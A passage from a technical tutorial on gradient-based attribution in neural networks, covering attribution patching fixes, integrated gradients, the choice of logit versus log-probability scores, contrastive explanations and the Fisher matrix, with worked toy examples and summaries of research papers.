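2. Recompute the estimated effect of every activation.
3. Repeat this for each layer.
4. Average the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction because an activation's estimate is zero when the method blocks its own layer.

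In the toy network, blocking the layer leaves only the direct effect, so the estimate becomes −0.555. This is less than half the true effect but large enough to show that the activation needs checking. GradDrop takes one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if the software reuses intermediate results.

In a test on Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues examined the three most serious misses that GradDrop corrected. For two of the neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so something else must have caused its error, perhaps cancellation between indirect paths.

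Effects can also cancel when averaged across prompts, as in the Jacobian lens. To prevent this, AtP* takes absolute values before averaging. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead separates the prompts. It studies why models express high confidence in wrong answers, and compares each wrong answer with a version of the prompt that contains the right one. The right answer lowered the model's confidence in some cases and raised it in others, so the paper calculates attributions only for cases where confidence fell sharply. This keeps opposite effects from cancelling, but the results don't cover cases where confidence rose.

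### Backup components

Backup components, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, can cause both attribution patching and activation patching to miss important components. Patching a backup has little effect while the main component works, and patching the main component has little effect because the backup compensates.

Kramár and colleagues suggest that GradDrop may partly help, since one of its estimates blocks the layer that compensates. Another approach is to remove many connections together. Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,000 highest-scoring connections between components in two three-billion-parameter models. These were less than 0.6% of all connections, but removing them eliminated 74–79% of the measured overconfidence, so backup paths could have preserved only about a quarter of it.

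They also removed the ten highest-scoring components of Qwen2.5-3B, separately and then together. On one dataset, the separate effects added up to about 20.3, but the joint effect was 8.5. Backup components would tend to produce the opposite pattern, with small separate effects and a larger joint one.

The same study found apparent false positives. Several early feedforward layers in Llama-3.2-3B scored highly, but replacing their outputs one at a time had no effect. Zhao and colleagues concluded that these layers only relay information. However, they replaced the outputs only at the last token, while the two versions of each prompt differed earlier, in the answer. This test would not have detected any effect that an early layer had at the answer's tokens.

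### How well AtP* works

Running a 1,024-token prompt through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, produces 2.7 billion neuron activations, far too many to patch one at a time. Kramár and colleagues therefore use gradients to decide which to check first.

They compared attribution patching with simpler ways to reduce the number of forward passes, such as patching random subsets of activations, or patching large blocks and then searching within the most important ones. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the activations with the largest true effects. The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and scored outputs by the negative log-probability of the correct next token.

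Ordinary attribution patching clearly outperformed all of these alternatives, and AtP* improved on it further. For attention components in the city-and-country test, most of the improvement came from the QK fix. GradDrop mainly corrected the rankings of a few neurons that the ordinary method had placed far too low. Its extra computation was less worthwhile over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt and largely averages out. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full method for a single pair of prompts, the QK fix alone for attention components over many pairs, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons over many pairs.

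AtP* was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. It did notably worse on indirect object identification when the researchers put clean activations into the corrupted run instead of the reverse. They could not explain this, and it matters in practice because Nanda's original method patches in that direction. The researchers also compared only rankings, so their tests do not show whether the predicted effect sizes were accurate.

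Kramár and colleagues also provide a check for remaining misses. A researcher sets aside the activations with the highest scores and patches random subsets of the rest. The results give an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on how large a missed effect could be.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Neither of these fixes removes saturation at the output. A more general remedy is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 for network inputs. It averages the gradient over a path between two values of the activation:

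1. Choose a baseline h′ to compare h with.
2. Take evenly spaced points on the straight line from h′ to h.
3. Compute the gradient at each point and average the results.
4. Multiply each entry of the average gradient by the corresponding entry of h − h′.

With f for the log-probability of the target, the exact score for entry i is

(h_i − h′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂h_i (h′ + α(h − h′)) dα.

In the toy network, let h be (6, 3) and the baseline (0, 3). Only the first entry changes, and its slope at five points along the path is as follows:

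| First entry | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.918 | 0.769 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.083 |

The average slope is 0.500, and multiplying it by 6 gives 3.00, which matches the actual difference. The exact scores for all entries always add up to f(h) − f(h′). This property, called completeness, holds because integrating a slope along a path gives the total change. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers typically use 20 to 300 points.

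Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how the entries share it. If the baseline is (0, 0), both entries change, and the result depends on the path:

| Path from (0, 0) to (6, 3) | First entry | Second entry | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First entry changes first | 1.10 | −0.05 | 1.05 |
| Straight line | 1.57 | −0.52 | 1.05 |
| Second entry changes first | 3.00 | −1.95 | 1.05 |

The straight line is the only path that satisfies a symmetry requirement together with other conditions, but Sarpong and Commey note that other paths are defensible under different conditions. With a zero baseline, the path can also pass through values that never occur in the network in practice. One alternative is to average the scores over many baselines from real data. Another is conductance, which moves the network's input along a path and measures how much of the change in output passes through each hidden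 neuron.

When a score has plateaus, averaging its slope at too few points along a path can give a poor estimate of the total change. Suppose the score rises by 1 along a logistic S-curve, with 96% of the rise in the middle fifth of the path. Averaging the slope at the midpoints of four equal segments gives an estimate of 0.13, because all four points miss the steepest part. With five segments, one midpoint falls exactly on the steepest part, and the estimate is 2.0. More points would solve the problem, but each one needs another forward and backward pass.

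SmoothGrad instead averages gradients over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. This helps when gradients vary erratically between nearby points, a problem called gradient shattering when it is extreme. If the gradients are averaged with their signs, the result is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the function. But noise helps with saturation only if it reaches beyond the flat region. At h = (6, 3), noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the average slope in the first entry from 0.047 to 0.091, still far below the 0.500 found along the path.

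Relevance-propagation methods change the backward pass instead. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the activations of each earlier layer, keeping the total the same. On simple ReLU networks without bias terms, one common version gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, so it has the same problem with saturation. DeepLIFT replaces the local slope of a nonlinear function with the ratio of its change in output to its change in input, both measured from a reference. In the attention example, this ratio is about 0.099, while the local slope is 0.0066. DeepLIFT's close relationship to integrated gradients does not hold in networks with attention or residual connections, so results from simpler networks may not carry over to transformers.

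### Bending the path away from flat regions

Researchers also use path averaging to find circuits, which are small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connection between two components as the change in the first component's output between two prompts, multiplied by the gradient with respect to the second component's input. EAP-IG replaces that gradient with its average over several points between the two prompts' activations.

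Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that the straight path can still spend much of its length in flat regions. For one connection in GPT-2 Small, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method, EAP-GP, lets the model's output determine the path:

1. Start at the original activation.
2. Measure the squared distance between the current output and the output for the corrupted activation.
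3. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the activation, and take a step of fixed length in the direction that reduces it fastest.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps, then average the gradients of the output score along the path.
5. Multiply this average by the difference between the original and corrupted activations.

They tested the resulting circuits in GPT-2 Small by keeping about 2.5% of its 32,491 connections and replacing the activations on the rest with values from the corrupted prompt. A score of 100% means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0% means it performs no better than the full model does on the corrupted prompt. The second task is to complete a range of years with a later year.

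| Method | Indirect object: score | Time | Later year: score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The gain on the first task is large, but EAP-GP took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG and over 18 times as long as EAP. Both path methods used five steps, so the comparison does not show how well EAP-IG would do with as much computing time as EAP-GP. The difference was small on some other tasks, such as a test of gender bias (92.7% against 90.8%).

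Using more than five steps sometimes lowered the score, which Zhang, Dong and colleagues attribute partly to unstable gradients near the corrupted activation. EAP-GP also multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference instead of following each step of the bent path, so its scores do not have to add up to the total change. Nor does its rule for choosing steps guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted activation. EAP-GP is therefore better supported as a way to rank connections than as a way to estimate the sizes of their effects.

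### Looking for patterns across gradients

*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticises this family of methods for needing carefully matched clean and corrupted prompts, and notes that different choices of corruption can produce different circuits. It also criticises them for reducing each component's gradients to a single number, which discards patterns that several components share.

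Their alternative, spectral circuit analysis, uses paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts. For each of 100 examples of a task, it computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights on five paraphrases and averages the results. Within each layer, it finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in these averages, treating attention and feedforward weights separately. A component scores highly if it contributes strongly to those directions and the gradients in its part of the layer consistently point the same way.

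On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, the resulting rankings of attention heads were about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG, and sometimes better. For indirect object identification, the method's top ten heads all belonged to a known circuit of 26 heads, as did EAP-IG's top ten. Ranking components by gradient size did only about as well as ranking them randomly.

This last result is evidence against using gradient size to measure importance, but it is only indirect evidence about activation gradients. A weight's gradient is the product of the activation entering the weight and the gradient at its output, so it can vanish in the same flat regions, and spectral analysis does not restore a signal that is missing from every paraphrase. EAP and its variants, which multiply the gradient by an actual change in activation, also outperformed the ranking by gradient size on all six tasks. The criticism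 therefore applies more strongly to using the gradient's size alone than to first-order predictions of a particular change.

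## How much does the result depend on the token and the output score chosen?

The gradient at an activation also depends on the target token and the score we differentiate. Changing either one can change both the length and the direction of the gradient, even when the network, the text and the activation stay the same.

### The least likely token has the largest gradient

In the toy network at h = (2, 1), the three possible targets give these gradients:

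| Target token | Probability | Gradient of log-probability | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.727 | (0.277, −0.263) | 0.382 |
| B | 0.268 | (−0.723, 0.737) | 1.032 |
| C | 0.005 | (−1.723, −1.263) | 2.136 |

The network almost never predicts C, yet the norm of C's gradient is more than five times that of A's. One reason is that log-probability measures relative change. A step of length 0.1 along C's gradient raises log p(C) by 0.213, which multiplies the probability by 1.24 but only raises it from 0.49% to 0.61%. A step of the same length along A's gradient raises log p(A) by 0.036, but raises the probability from 72.7% to 75.4%. In percentage points, A's increase is 23 times C's.

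The gradient's norm also depends on the positions of the unembedding rows. It equals 1 − p(y) times the distance between the target's row and the weighted average of its competitors' rows. That distance is 1.40 for A, 1.41 for B and 2.15 for C. The norms for A and B therefore differ almost entirely because the network assigns the two tokens different probabilities. C's greater distance also increases its norm.

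If the target is always the correct answer, a large norm on one prompt may therefore show only that the model was wrong.

### Correct options, wrong options and digits

Liu and Chu checked whether their account of prompt sensitivity depended on the target token. They compared the letter of the correct option with the letter of a random wrong option and with a random digit from 0 to 9. The bounds on the change in log-probability followed similar trends through the layers for correct and wrong options, and the bound was higher for digits. The actual changes were similar for correct and wrong options but much smaller for digits.

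The distance between the two prompts' hidden states is the same for every target, so the digits' higher bound must come from larger gradients. The toy network can produce the same pattern. If h moves by (0.3, −0.4), a step of length 0.5, the results are:

| Target token | Bound | Actual change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.191 | +0.146 |
| B | 0.516 | −0.554 |
| C | 1.068 | −0.054 |

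C has the highest bound but changes least, because the step is almost perpendicular to its gradient.

Liu and Chu attribute the small changes for digits to the digits' low probabilities, since two low values can't differ by much. This is true of probabilities but not of their logarithms. When a probability falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001, its logarithm falls by 2.3 nats, the same as when it falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Another possible explanation is that some templates make all the option letters far more likely while hardly affecting the digits.

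They conclude that their analysis holds for any target token. The inequality does hold for every token to first order, but they use the bound to explain how much the output changes, and here the target with the highest bound changed least. This comparison isolates the gradient's norm better than their comparison of different models, because the prompts and hidden states are identical. It is good evidence against using the norm to compare the sensitivity of different tokens, but weaker evidence about using it to compare prompts for one fixed token.

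### Logit, probability or log-probability?

We can also keep the token and change the score. The table gives the norm of each gradient at h = (2, 1):

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.414 |
| Log-probability | 0.382 | 1.032 | 2.136 |
| Probability | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.010 |

C is the most sensitive token by log-probability and by far the least sensitive by probability. The two gradients are closely related, because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm:

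∇p(y) = p(y) × ∇log p(y).

The gradients of log-probability and probability point in the same direction, so for one prompt and one target they rank activations identically. The choice matters when we compare or average gradients from different prompts. Log-probability gives most weight to prompts where the target is unlikely, whereas probability gives most weight to prompts where the target is neither very likely nor very unlikely.

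*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) compares these scores in an image classifier using Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a hidden layer by the gradient of a class score and displays the result as a heatmap over the image. Heatmaps from probabilities and log-probabilities were almost indistinguishable, as expected from the proportionality. They differed visibly with a variant that averages gradients over a series of inputs, because p(y) varies along the series.

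They generally favour scores taken after the softmax. The usual training loss is the negative log-probability of the correct class, so the gradient of that log-probability captures an activation's whole effect on the loss. The gradient of the correct class's logit captures only part of that effect, because the loss also depends on the other logits. They make an exception for methods that use a single local gradient, which may work better with logits because probability gradients vanish when the model is confident.

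The logit difference avoids that problem at the last hidden state. For A against B, its gradient is w_A − w_B = (1, −1), however confident the network is. At h = (6, 3), where the norm for log p(A) has shrunk to 0.067, the norm for the logit difference is still 1.414. First-order predictions are exact at this layer because the logit difference is linear in h. Changing h from (2, 1) to (1, 2) moves the logit difference from 1 to −1, which matches the predicted change of −2. In earlier layers, the gradient varies with the activations, so the predictions are again approximate.

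### Adding the same amount to every logit

Logits have a weakness that probabilities and log-probabilities do not share. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that this number can vary with the input. If q(h) is any smooth function and each new logit is

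z̃_v(h) = z_v(h) + q(h),

the predictions stay the same for every h, but each logit's gradient changes by ∇q(h). Since q can be anything, so can the gradient of a single logit.

For example, suppose we add five times the second entry of h to every logit in the toy network. The rows become (1, 5), (0, 6) and (−1, 4), and the logits at h = (2, 1) become 7, 6 and 2. The probabilities are still 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. The gradient of A's logit changes from (1, 0) to (1, 5), which makes the second entry look five times as important as the first. The average row also gains 5 in its second entry, so the gradient of log p(A) remains (0.277, −0.263).

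Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a standard image classifier. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit. The altered network gave exactly the same probabilities as the original. But the highlighted area in Grad-CAM heatmaps made from the logits for a football, a maze and a dog moved to the top left corner of the image, while heatmaps made from the probabilities did not change.

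Ordinary training would not remove such an addition, because it has no effect on the loss. Two networks could therefore make the same predictions but have very different logit gradients. The demonstration covers only a few images and a deliberate alteration, so it shows that logit gradients can mislead badly but not that they usually do.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret models. They hypothesise that these gradients look sensible in ordinary networks because a class's logit acts as an unnormalised log-density, a score for how typical an image is of that class. The logit's gradient would then reflect the network's implicit picture of the class more than how it chooses between classes.

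To test this, they trained image classifiers with a penalty that brought the implicit densities closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients of these classifiers were better for finding pixels that could be removed without reducing accuracy, even when the pixels were removed from another network's input. A penalty with the opposite effect made the gradients worse. However, a network trained to have smaller gradients did about as well as the one trained to match densities, so smoothness may explain part of the improvement.

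### Why logits often work anyway

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call using a single logit somewhat unprincipled but report that it tends to work in practice. An answer's logit often rises and falls with its log-probability, but it doesn't level off as the model becomes confident. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping the mean of the logits at zero to reduce the problem of components that raise many logits together.

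Subtracting the mean also removes the ambiguity that Srinivas and Fleuret describe, since anything added to every logit raises the mean by the same amount. At the last hidden state, the gradient of the centred logit is the target's row minus the unweighted average of all the rows, whereas the log-probability gradient uses an average weighted by each token's probability. The centred logit therefore compares the target equally with every token in the vocabulary, including thousands that the model would never predict in that context.

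Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, provide some evidence for using logits as the output score. They trained image classifiers to output a chosen class whenever a particular trigger pattern appeared, so they knew which pixels had caused the prediction. Gradient methods and path-averaging methods located the trigger better when explaining the logit than when explaining the probability. The study also tested whether restoring the highlighted pixels undid the false prediction, and on this measure neither score was consistently better for gradient methods. Grad-CAM-type methods did better with probabilities. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew.

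Log-probability gradients can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a small, rapid ripple to the loss can greatly change its gradient. For example, a ripple of 0.001 × sin(1000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1. The ripple changes the predictions slightly, whereas shifting all the logits equally changes logit gradients without affecting any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret also note that noise can easily obscure gradients close to zero, such as those on confident predictions.

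### Choosing a score for patching

Activation patching also needs an output score, and Heimersheim and Nanda's advice on choosing one applies directly to attribution patching. They consider log-probability a good score but list three drawbacks:

- **Saturation.** The log-probability flattens as the model becomes confident. For the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", the log-probability of the answer in GPT-2 Medium levels off after layer 17.
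- **Unspecificity.** In a sentence about John and Mary, the log-probability of "Mary" rises if a component makes all names more likely. It also rises if the component favours Mary over John.
- **Inhibition.** A component can make an answer more likely by raising its logit or by lowering the logits of its rivals, and log-probability does not distinguish between the two.

Probabilities also saturate and are unspecific, and the same change in a logit can affect them very differently. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Scores such as accuracy or the answer's rank are useful for confirming a finding, but we cannot use them for attribution patching because they stay constant and then jump, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere.

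When scores disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, the amount a component's output adds to the logit difference doesn't depend on what the other components contribute, whereas the amount it adds to the probability does.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference. They patched attention heads in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where two heads are known to lower the correct name's logit. When they made the corrupted prompts by swapping names, they found both heads using the logit difference but only one using probability. This is probably because the correct name already has a low probability in the corrupted run, so these heads can't lower it much further.

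The logit difference can also be seriously misleading, because it can rise when a patch damages the model. Suppose a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary gives the wrong name a probability of 95% and the right name 4.7%, for a logit difference of −3.0. A patch that breaks the model, leaving every token equally likely, raises the difference to zero. By this score, the patch seems to have restored much of the correct behaviour, even though the log-probability of the right name has fallen from −3.1 to −10.8.

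The score also depends only on the logits of the two chosen tokens. If h in the toy network moves from (2, 1) to (−1, −2), the logit difference between A and B stays at 1, but the probability of A falls from 73% to 2%, and almost all the rest goes to C.

Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately and computing several scores. Extra scores take little compute for gradients too, since each needs only one more backward pass through the same stored activations.

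### Why this token and not that one?

A contrastive explanation is an account of why a model predicted one token (the target) instead of another (the foil). The gradient of the difference between the two tokens' logits is the natural tool for this.

The choice of foil can reverse the result. In the toy network, the gradient for A against B is (1, −1), while for A against C it is (2, 1). Raising the second entry of h therefore counts against A when the foil is B but in its favour when the foil is C. The ordinary log-probability gradient is the average of these contrasts, weighted by the foils' probabilities:

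g = Σ_v p(v) (w_y − w_v).

For A, this is 0.268 × (1, −1) + 0.005 × (2, 1), or (0.277, −0.263). There is no term for A because its contrast with itself is zero. So the log-probability gradient is already contrastive, but its foil is a mixture of all the other tokens. Here that mixture is almost entirely B.

*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated experiments by Wang and Wang to test this kind of weighted contrast in image classifiers. The experiments changed images very slightly in the direction of different gradients. Following the logit gradient raised the logit, while the weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. A contrast with only the strongest rival class had a similar effect to the weighted contrast.

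They also examined bird photographs where the classifier gave the second most likely species a probability above 10%. They used Grad-CAM to find the regions favouring that species and blurred everything else. The second species' share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 28.8% to 46.1% when they used logits to find the regions, and to 75.9% when they used probabilities. This is strong evidence that contrast matters for telling similar classes apart, though the test measures competition between classes, which a logit gradient leaves out.

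Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied contrasts to language models. Predicting a word involves its part of speech, number and meaning, among other things, and an ordinary gradient mixes the evidence for all of them. For "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicted "barking". Multiplying the input by the ordinary gradient gave the highest score to "from", which explains the "-ing" form. The contrastive version, which compares "barking" with a foil (an alternative word), pointed to "dog" when the foil was "crying" and to "stop" when it was "walking".

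The contrastive method was tested on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" rules out "herself". For two models, with 1.5 and 2.7 billion parameters, contrastive scores generally ranked such deciding words higher than ordinary scores did. Ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random ones. Contrastive scores usually had a larger advantage when the deciding word was further from the predicted word.

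Foils that the model ruled out with similar evidence also tended to be related to each other. With "he" as the target, one group included "she", "her" and "herself".

The benefit to human readers was smaller. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient × input scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones.

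Even a contrastive gradient can miss the deciding word. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, instead divided the logit difference among the input tokens. They calculated how much each token's vector adds to the difference at every attention layer, then traced those amounts back to the original tokens. For "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 Small favoured "has" over "have" by 3.1 logits. Their method attributed this difference to "report", the noun the verb must agree with, but the two contrastive gradient methods did not.

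Across several models, this decomposition agreed with the rules of grammar more consistently than contrastive gradients did. Both studies assume that the model relies on the same words a grammarian would. A method could score poorly because the model used a different clue, so a direct intervention would give stronger evidence of what caused the predictions.

### Answers of several tokens

Many answers are longer than one token. The log-probability of an answer y₁, …, y_n after a prompt x is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

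log p(y₁, …, y_n | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

The gradient of the sum is the sum of the gradients, and one backward pass computes it.

The least likely tokens tend to dominate this sum. Suppose the answer is A followed by C, and a prompt activation passes unchanged into the last hidden state at both positions, so that the state is (2, 1) at each. The combined gradient is (−1.45, −1.53), which is 10 degrees from C's gradient and almost exactly perpendicular to A's. A small step along it would make C more likely and leave A's probability almost unchanged. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths easier to compare but does not change its direction.

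The gradient also depends on the activation's position. A prompt activation can affect every term in the sum, while an activation within the answer can affect only the terms for later tokens. Gradients at prompt tokens may therefore be larger simply because they include more terms.

Using a single token from a long answer avoids the sum but can discard most of the meaning. Liu and Chu used the last token for the Alpaca tasks, but in ordinary prose that token is often a full stop. They leave the analysis of multi-step generation to future work.

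We can also contrast longer answers by subtracting one answer's log-probability from the other's. If the answers begin with the same tokens, the log-probabilities of those tokens cancel exactly, because the model predicts them from the same context. At the first token that differs, the context is still the same, so the softmax's normalising terms cancel and leave a logit difference. After that, the contexts differ and the normalising terms no longer cancel.

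The result also depends on whether the model or the researcher wrote the answer. Text supplied by a researcher can contain tokens the model would be unlikely to produce, and one unusual name or misspelling can account for most of the gradient. Text sampled from the model contains such tokens less often. At h = (2, 1), the gradient norm averages 0.565 for a sampled token, compared with 2.136 if the researcher supplies C and 0.382 for the model's most likely token.

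Even for sampled text, the gradient treats the tokens as fixed. During generation, changing an activation could lead the model to choose a different early token and then continue quite differently. The gradient omits this effect because choosing a token is a discrete step. It measures how the probability of one particular text would change, which may be a poor guide to how the model's writing would change.

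A model can also express the same answer in several ways. If A and B were two spellings of the same answer, the relevant score would be the logarithm of their combined probability (0.995). The gradient of this score has a norm of 0.011, compared with 0.382 for A alone, so most of A's apparent sensitivity would come from the choice between the two spellings.

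## Can sensitivity be measured without choosing a token?

The Fisher matrix measures how sensitive the whole next-token distribution is to a change in an activation, so it needs no target token. It combines the log-probability gradients of all the tokens, and half of its quadratic form approximates the KL divergence that a small change causes. Researchers have used it to choose steering directions, rank input words and compare prompts. Like the gradient, it describes the network only near one activation, and it shrinks when the model is confident.

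### Averaging the gradients of all the tokens

We could try to avoid choosing a token by averaging the gradients of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This always gives zero. Let g_v be the gradient of log p(v). Multiplying it by p(v) gives the gradient of the probability itself, so

Σ_v p(v) g_v = Σ_v ∇p(v) = ∇ Σ_v p(v) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so a change at any layer that raises some of them must lower others. The table shows the calculation for the toy network at h = (2, 1), along with each token's squared gradient norm multiplied by its probability.

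| Token | Probability | Gradient g_v | p(v) × g_v | p(v) × squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.727 | (0.277, −0.263) | (0.2018, −0.1911) | 0.1062 |
| B | 0.268 | (−0.723, 0.737) | (−0.1934, 0.1973) | 0.2852 |
| C | 0.005 | (−1.723, −1.263) | (−0.0084, −0.0062) | 0.0224 |
| Sum | 1 | | (0, 0) | 0.4138 |

Squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel in this way. The Fisher matrix therefore averages the outer product of each gradient with itself, which is the table of products of every pair of the gradient's entries:

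F = Σ_v p(v) g_v g_vᵀ.

In the toy network, F has the rows (0.210, −0.185) and (−0.185, 0.204). For a step Δ, ΔᵀFΔ is the average over all tokens of (g_v · Δ)², the squared first-order prediction. *GIF* (2026), a paper on tracking information flow through language models, similarly describes Fisher information as the average squared local sensitivity of a distribution. The trace of F, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the expected squared gradient norm, which is 0.414 here. B has a probability of only 27% but accounts for more than two thirds of the trace because its gradient is much longer than A's.

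At the last hidden state, F is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, weighted by the token probabilities. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives this from the gradient, w_v minus the average row. ΔᵀFΔ is therefore the variance of the changes in the logits. For a step of 1 in the second entry of h, it is 0.204, the same variance that gave the curvature of log p(A) earlier. A step that raises every logit equally changes no probability and has a variance of zero.

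### The link to KL divergence

The KL divergence from the original distribution p to the changed distribution p′ is

KL = Σ_v p(v) [log p(v) − log p′(v)].

This is the average fall in log-probability, weighted by the original probabilities. It is zero if the distribution stays the same and positive otherwise. To connect it with the Fisher matrix:

1. Expand each token's new log-probability to second order. The change is approximately g_v · Δ + ½ΔᵀH_vΔ, where H_v is the Hessian of log p(v).
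2. Average these changes using the original probabilities. The gradient terms add up to zero, which leaves KL ≈ −½Δᵀ(Σ_v p(v) H_v)Δ.
3. Differentiate the equation Σ_v p(v) g_v = 0. The result is Σ_v p(v) H_v + F = 0, so the average Hessian is −F.
4. Substitute this into the approximation from step 2.

The result is

KL ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ.

Liu and colleagues explain why this measure has to be second-order. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is also zero, and a first-order prediction would be zero for every step.

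At the last hidden state, the KL divergence is also exactly the error in the first-order prediction for every target token:

actual change in log p(y) = g_y · Δ − KL.

The same term appears for every y because it comes from the softmax's normalising sum. In the first test of the toy network, which added 1 to the second entry of h, the gap of 0.1135 between the predicted and actual changes in log p(A) is therefore the KL divergence between the two distributions. The Fisher matrix F estimates this divergence as ½ × 0.204 = 0.102. So at this layer, F estimates both how far the distribution moves and the error in the gradient's prediction.

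*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the approximation on small changes to hidden activations, across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt from 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. This is strong evidence that the approximation works for small changes in real networks, but it does not establish how small a change has to be.

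### Sensitive and insensitive directions

The eigenvectors of F are directions that the matrix stretches without turning, and each eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. A small step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ causes a KL divergence of about ½λs². In the toy network, the eigenvalues are 0.392 and 0.022, so a small step in the more sensitive direction causes about 18 times as much KL divergence as an equally long step in the other.

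The sensitive direction is (0.714, −0.701). Moving along it raises A's logit and lowers B's, and these two tokens hold almost all the probability. Moving along the insensitive direction, (0.701, 0.714), raises both logits by nearly the same amount. This reduces C's probability, which is only 0.5% to begin with.

| Direction | Length of step | ½ΔᵀFΔ | Actual KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, towards A | 0.1 | 0.00196 | 0.00192 |
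| Sensitive, towards A | 1 | 0.196 | 0.152 |
| Sensitive, towards B | 1 | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| Insensitive, away from C | 0.1 | 0.00011 | 0.00010 |
| Insensitive, away from C | 1 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

The quadratic form gives the same value for a step and its reverse. The actual divergences differ because a step towards A makes the prediction more confident, while a step towards B makes it less confident and then reverses it. The difference is negligible for very small steps but large for steps of length 1.

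Whether a direction is insensitive depends on the activation. If another text made C likely, moving away from C would change the distribution much more.

### The Fisher matrix at earlier layers

Let J be the Jacobian of the last hidden state with respect to an earlier activation. A small step Δ at the earlier activation moves the last hidden state by about JΔ, so the KL divergence is approximately ½(JΔ)ᵀF(JΔ). The Fisher matrix for the earlier activation is therefore

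G = JᵀFJ.

Averaging outer products gives the same result, because each token's gradient at the earlier activation is Jᵀg_v. Mathematicians call G a pullback metric. A metric is a rule for measuring the length of small steps, and G measures a step at the earlier layer by its effect on the output. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) applies the same rule to a model's parameters, where steps of equal ordinary length can also change the output distribution by different amounts.

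The formula for G contains only first derivatives of the layers, but Liu and colleagues prove that G is exactly the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at the starting point, even if the layers are strongly curved. The layers' curvature has no effect on this result because it is multiplied by the gradient of the KL divergence, which is zero at that point. Curvature does affect the third-order error, so the approximation can still be inaccurate at short distances in a strongly curved network.

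In the one-token toy network, the earlier layer adds half of the first entry of k to the second. At k, G has the rows (0.076, −0.083) and (−0.083, 0.204), with eigenvalues 0.245 and 0.035. The most sensitive direction is (0.443, −0.897), which mainly changes the second entry of k. The first entry matters less than it does at h because changing it in k changes both entries of h, and the effects of those two changes on the output partly cancel.

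### Why a gradient does not fix the best direction

The gradient g gives the direction of steepest ascent among steps of equal length, so it depends on how we measure length. Suppose we make the toy network store ten times the second entry of h and divide the second entry of every unembedding row by ten. The predictions stay the same, but the gradient of log p(A) becomes (0.277, −0.026). A step along this gradient corresponds to (0.277, −0.0026) in the original units, so it changes almost only the first entry. A step along the original gradient changes both entries by similar amounts.

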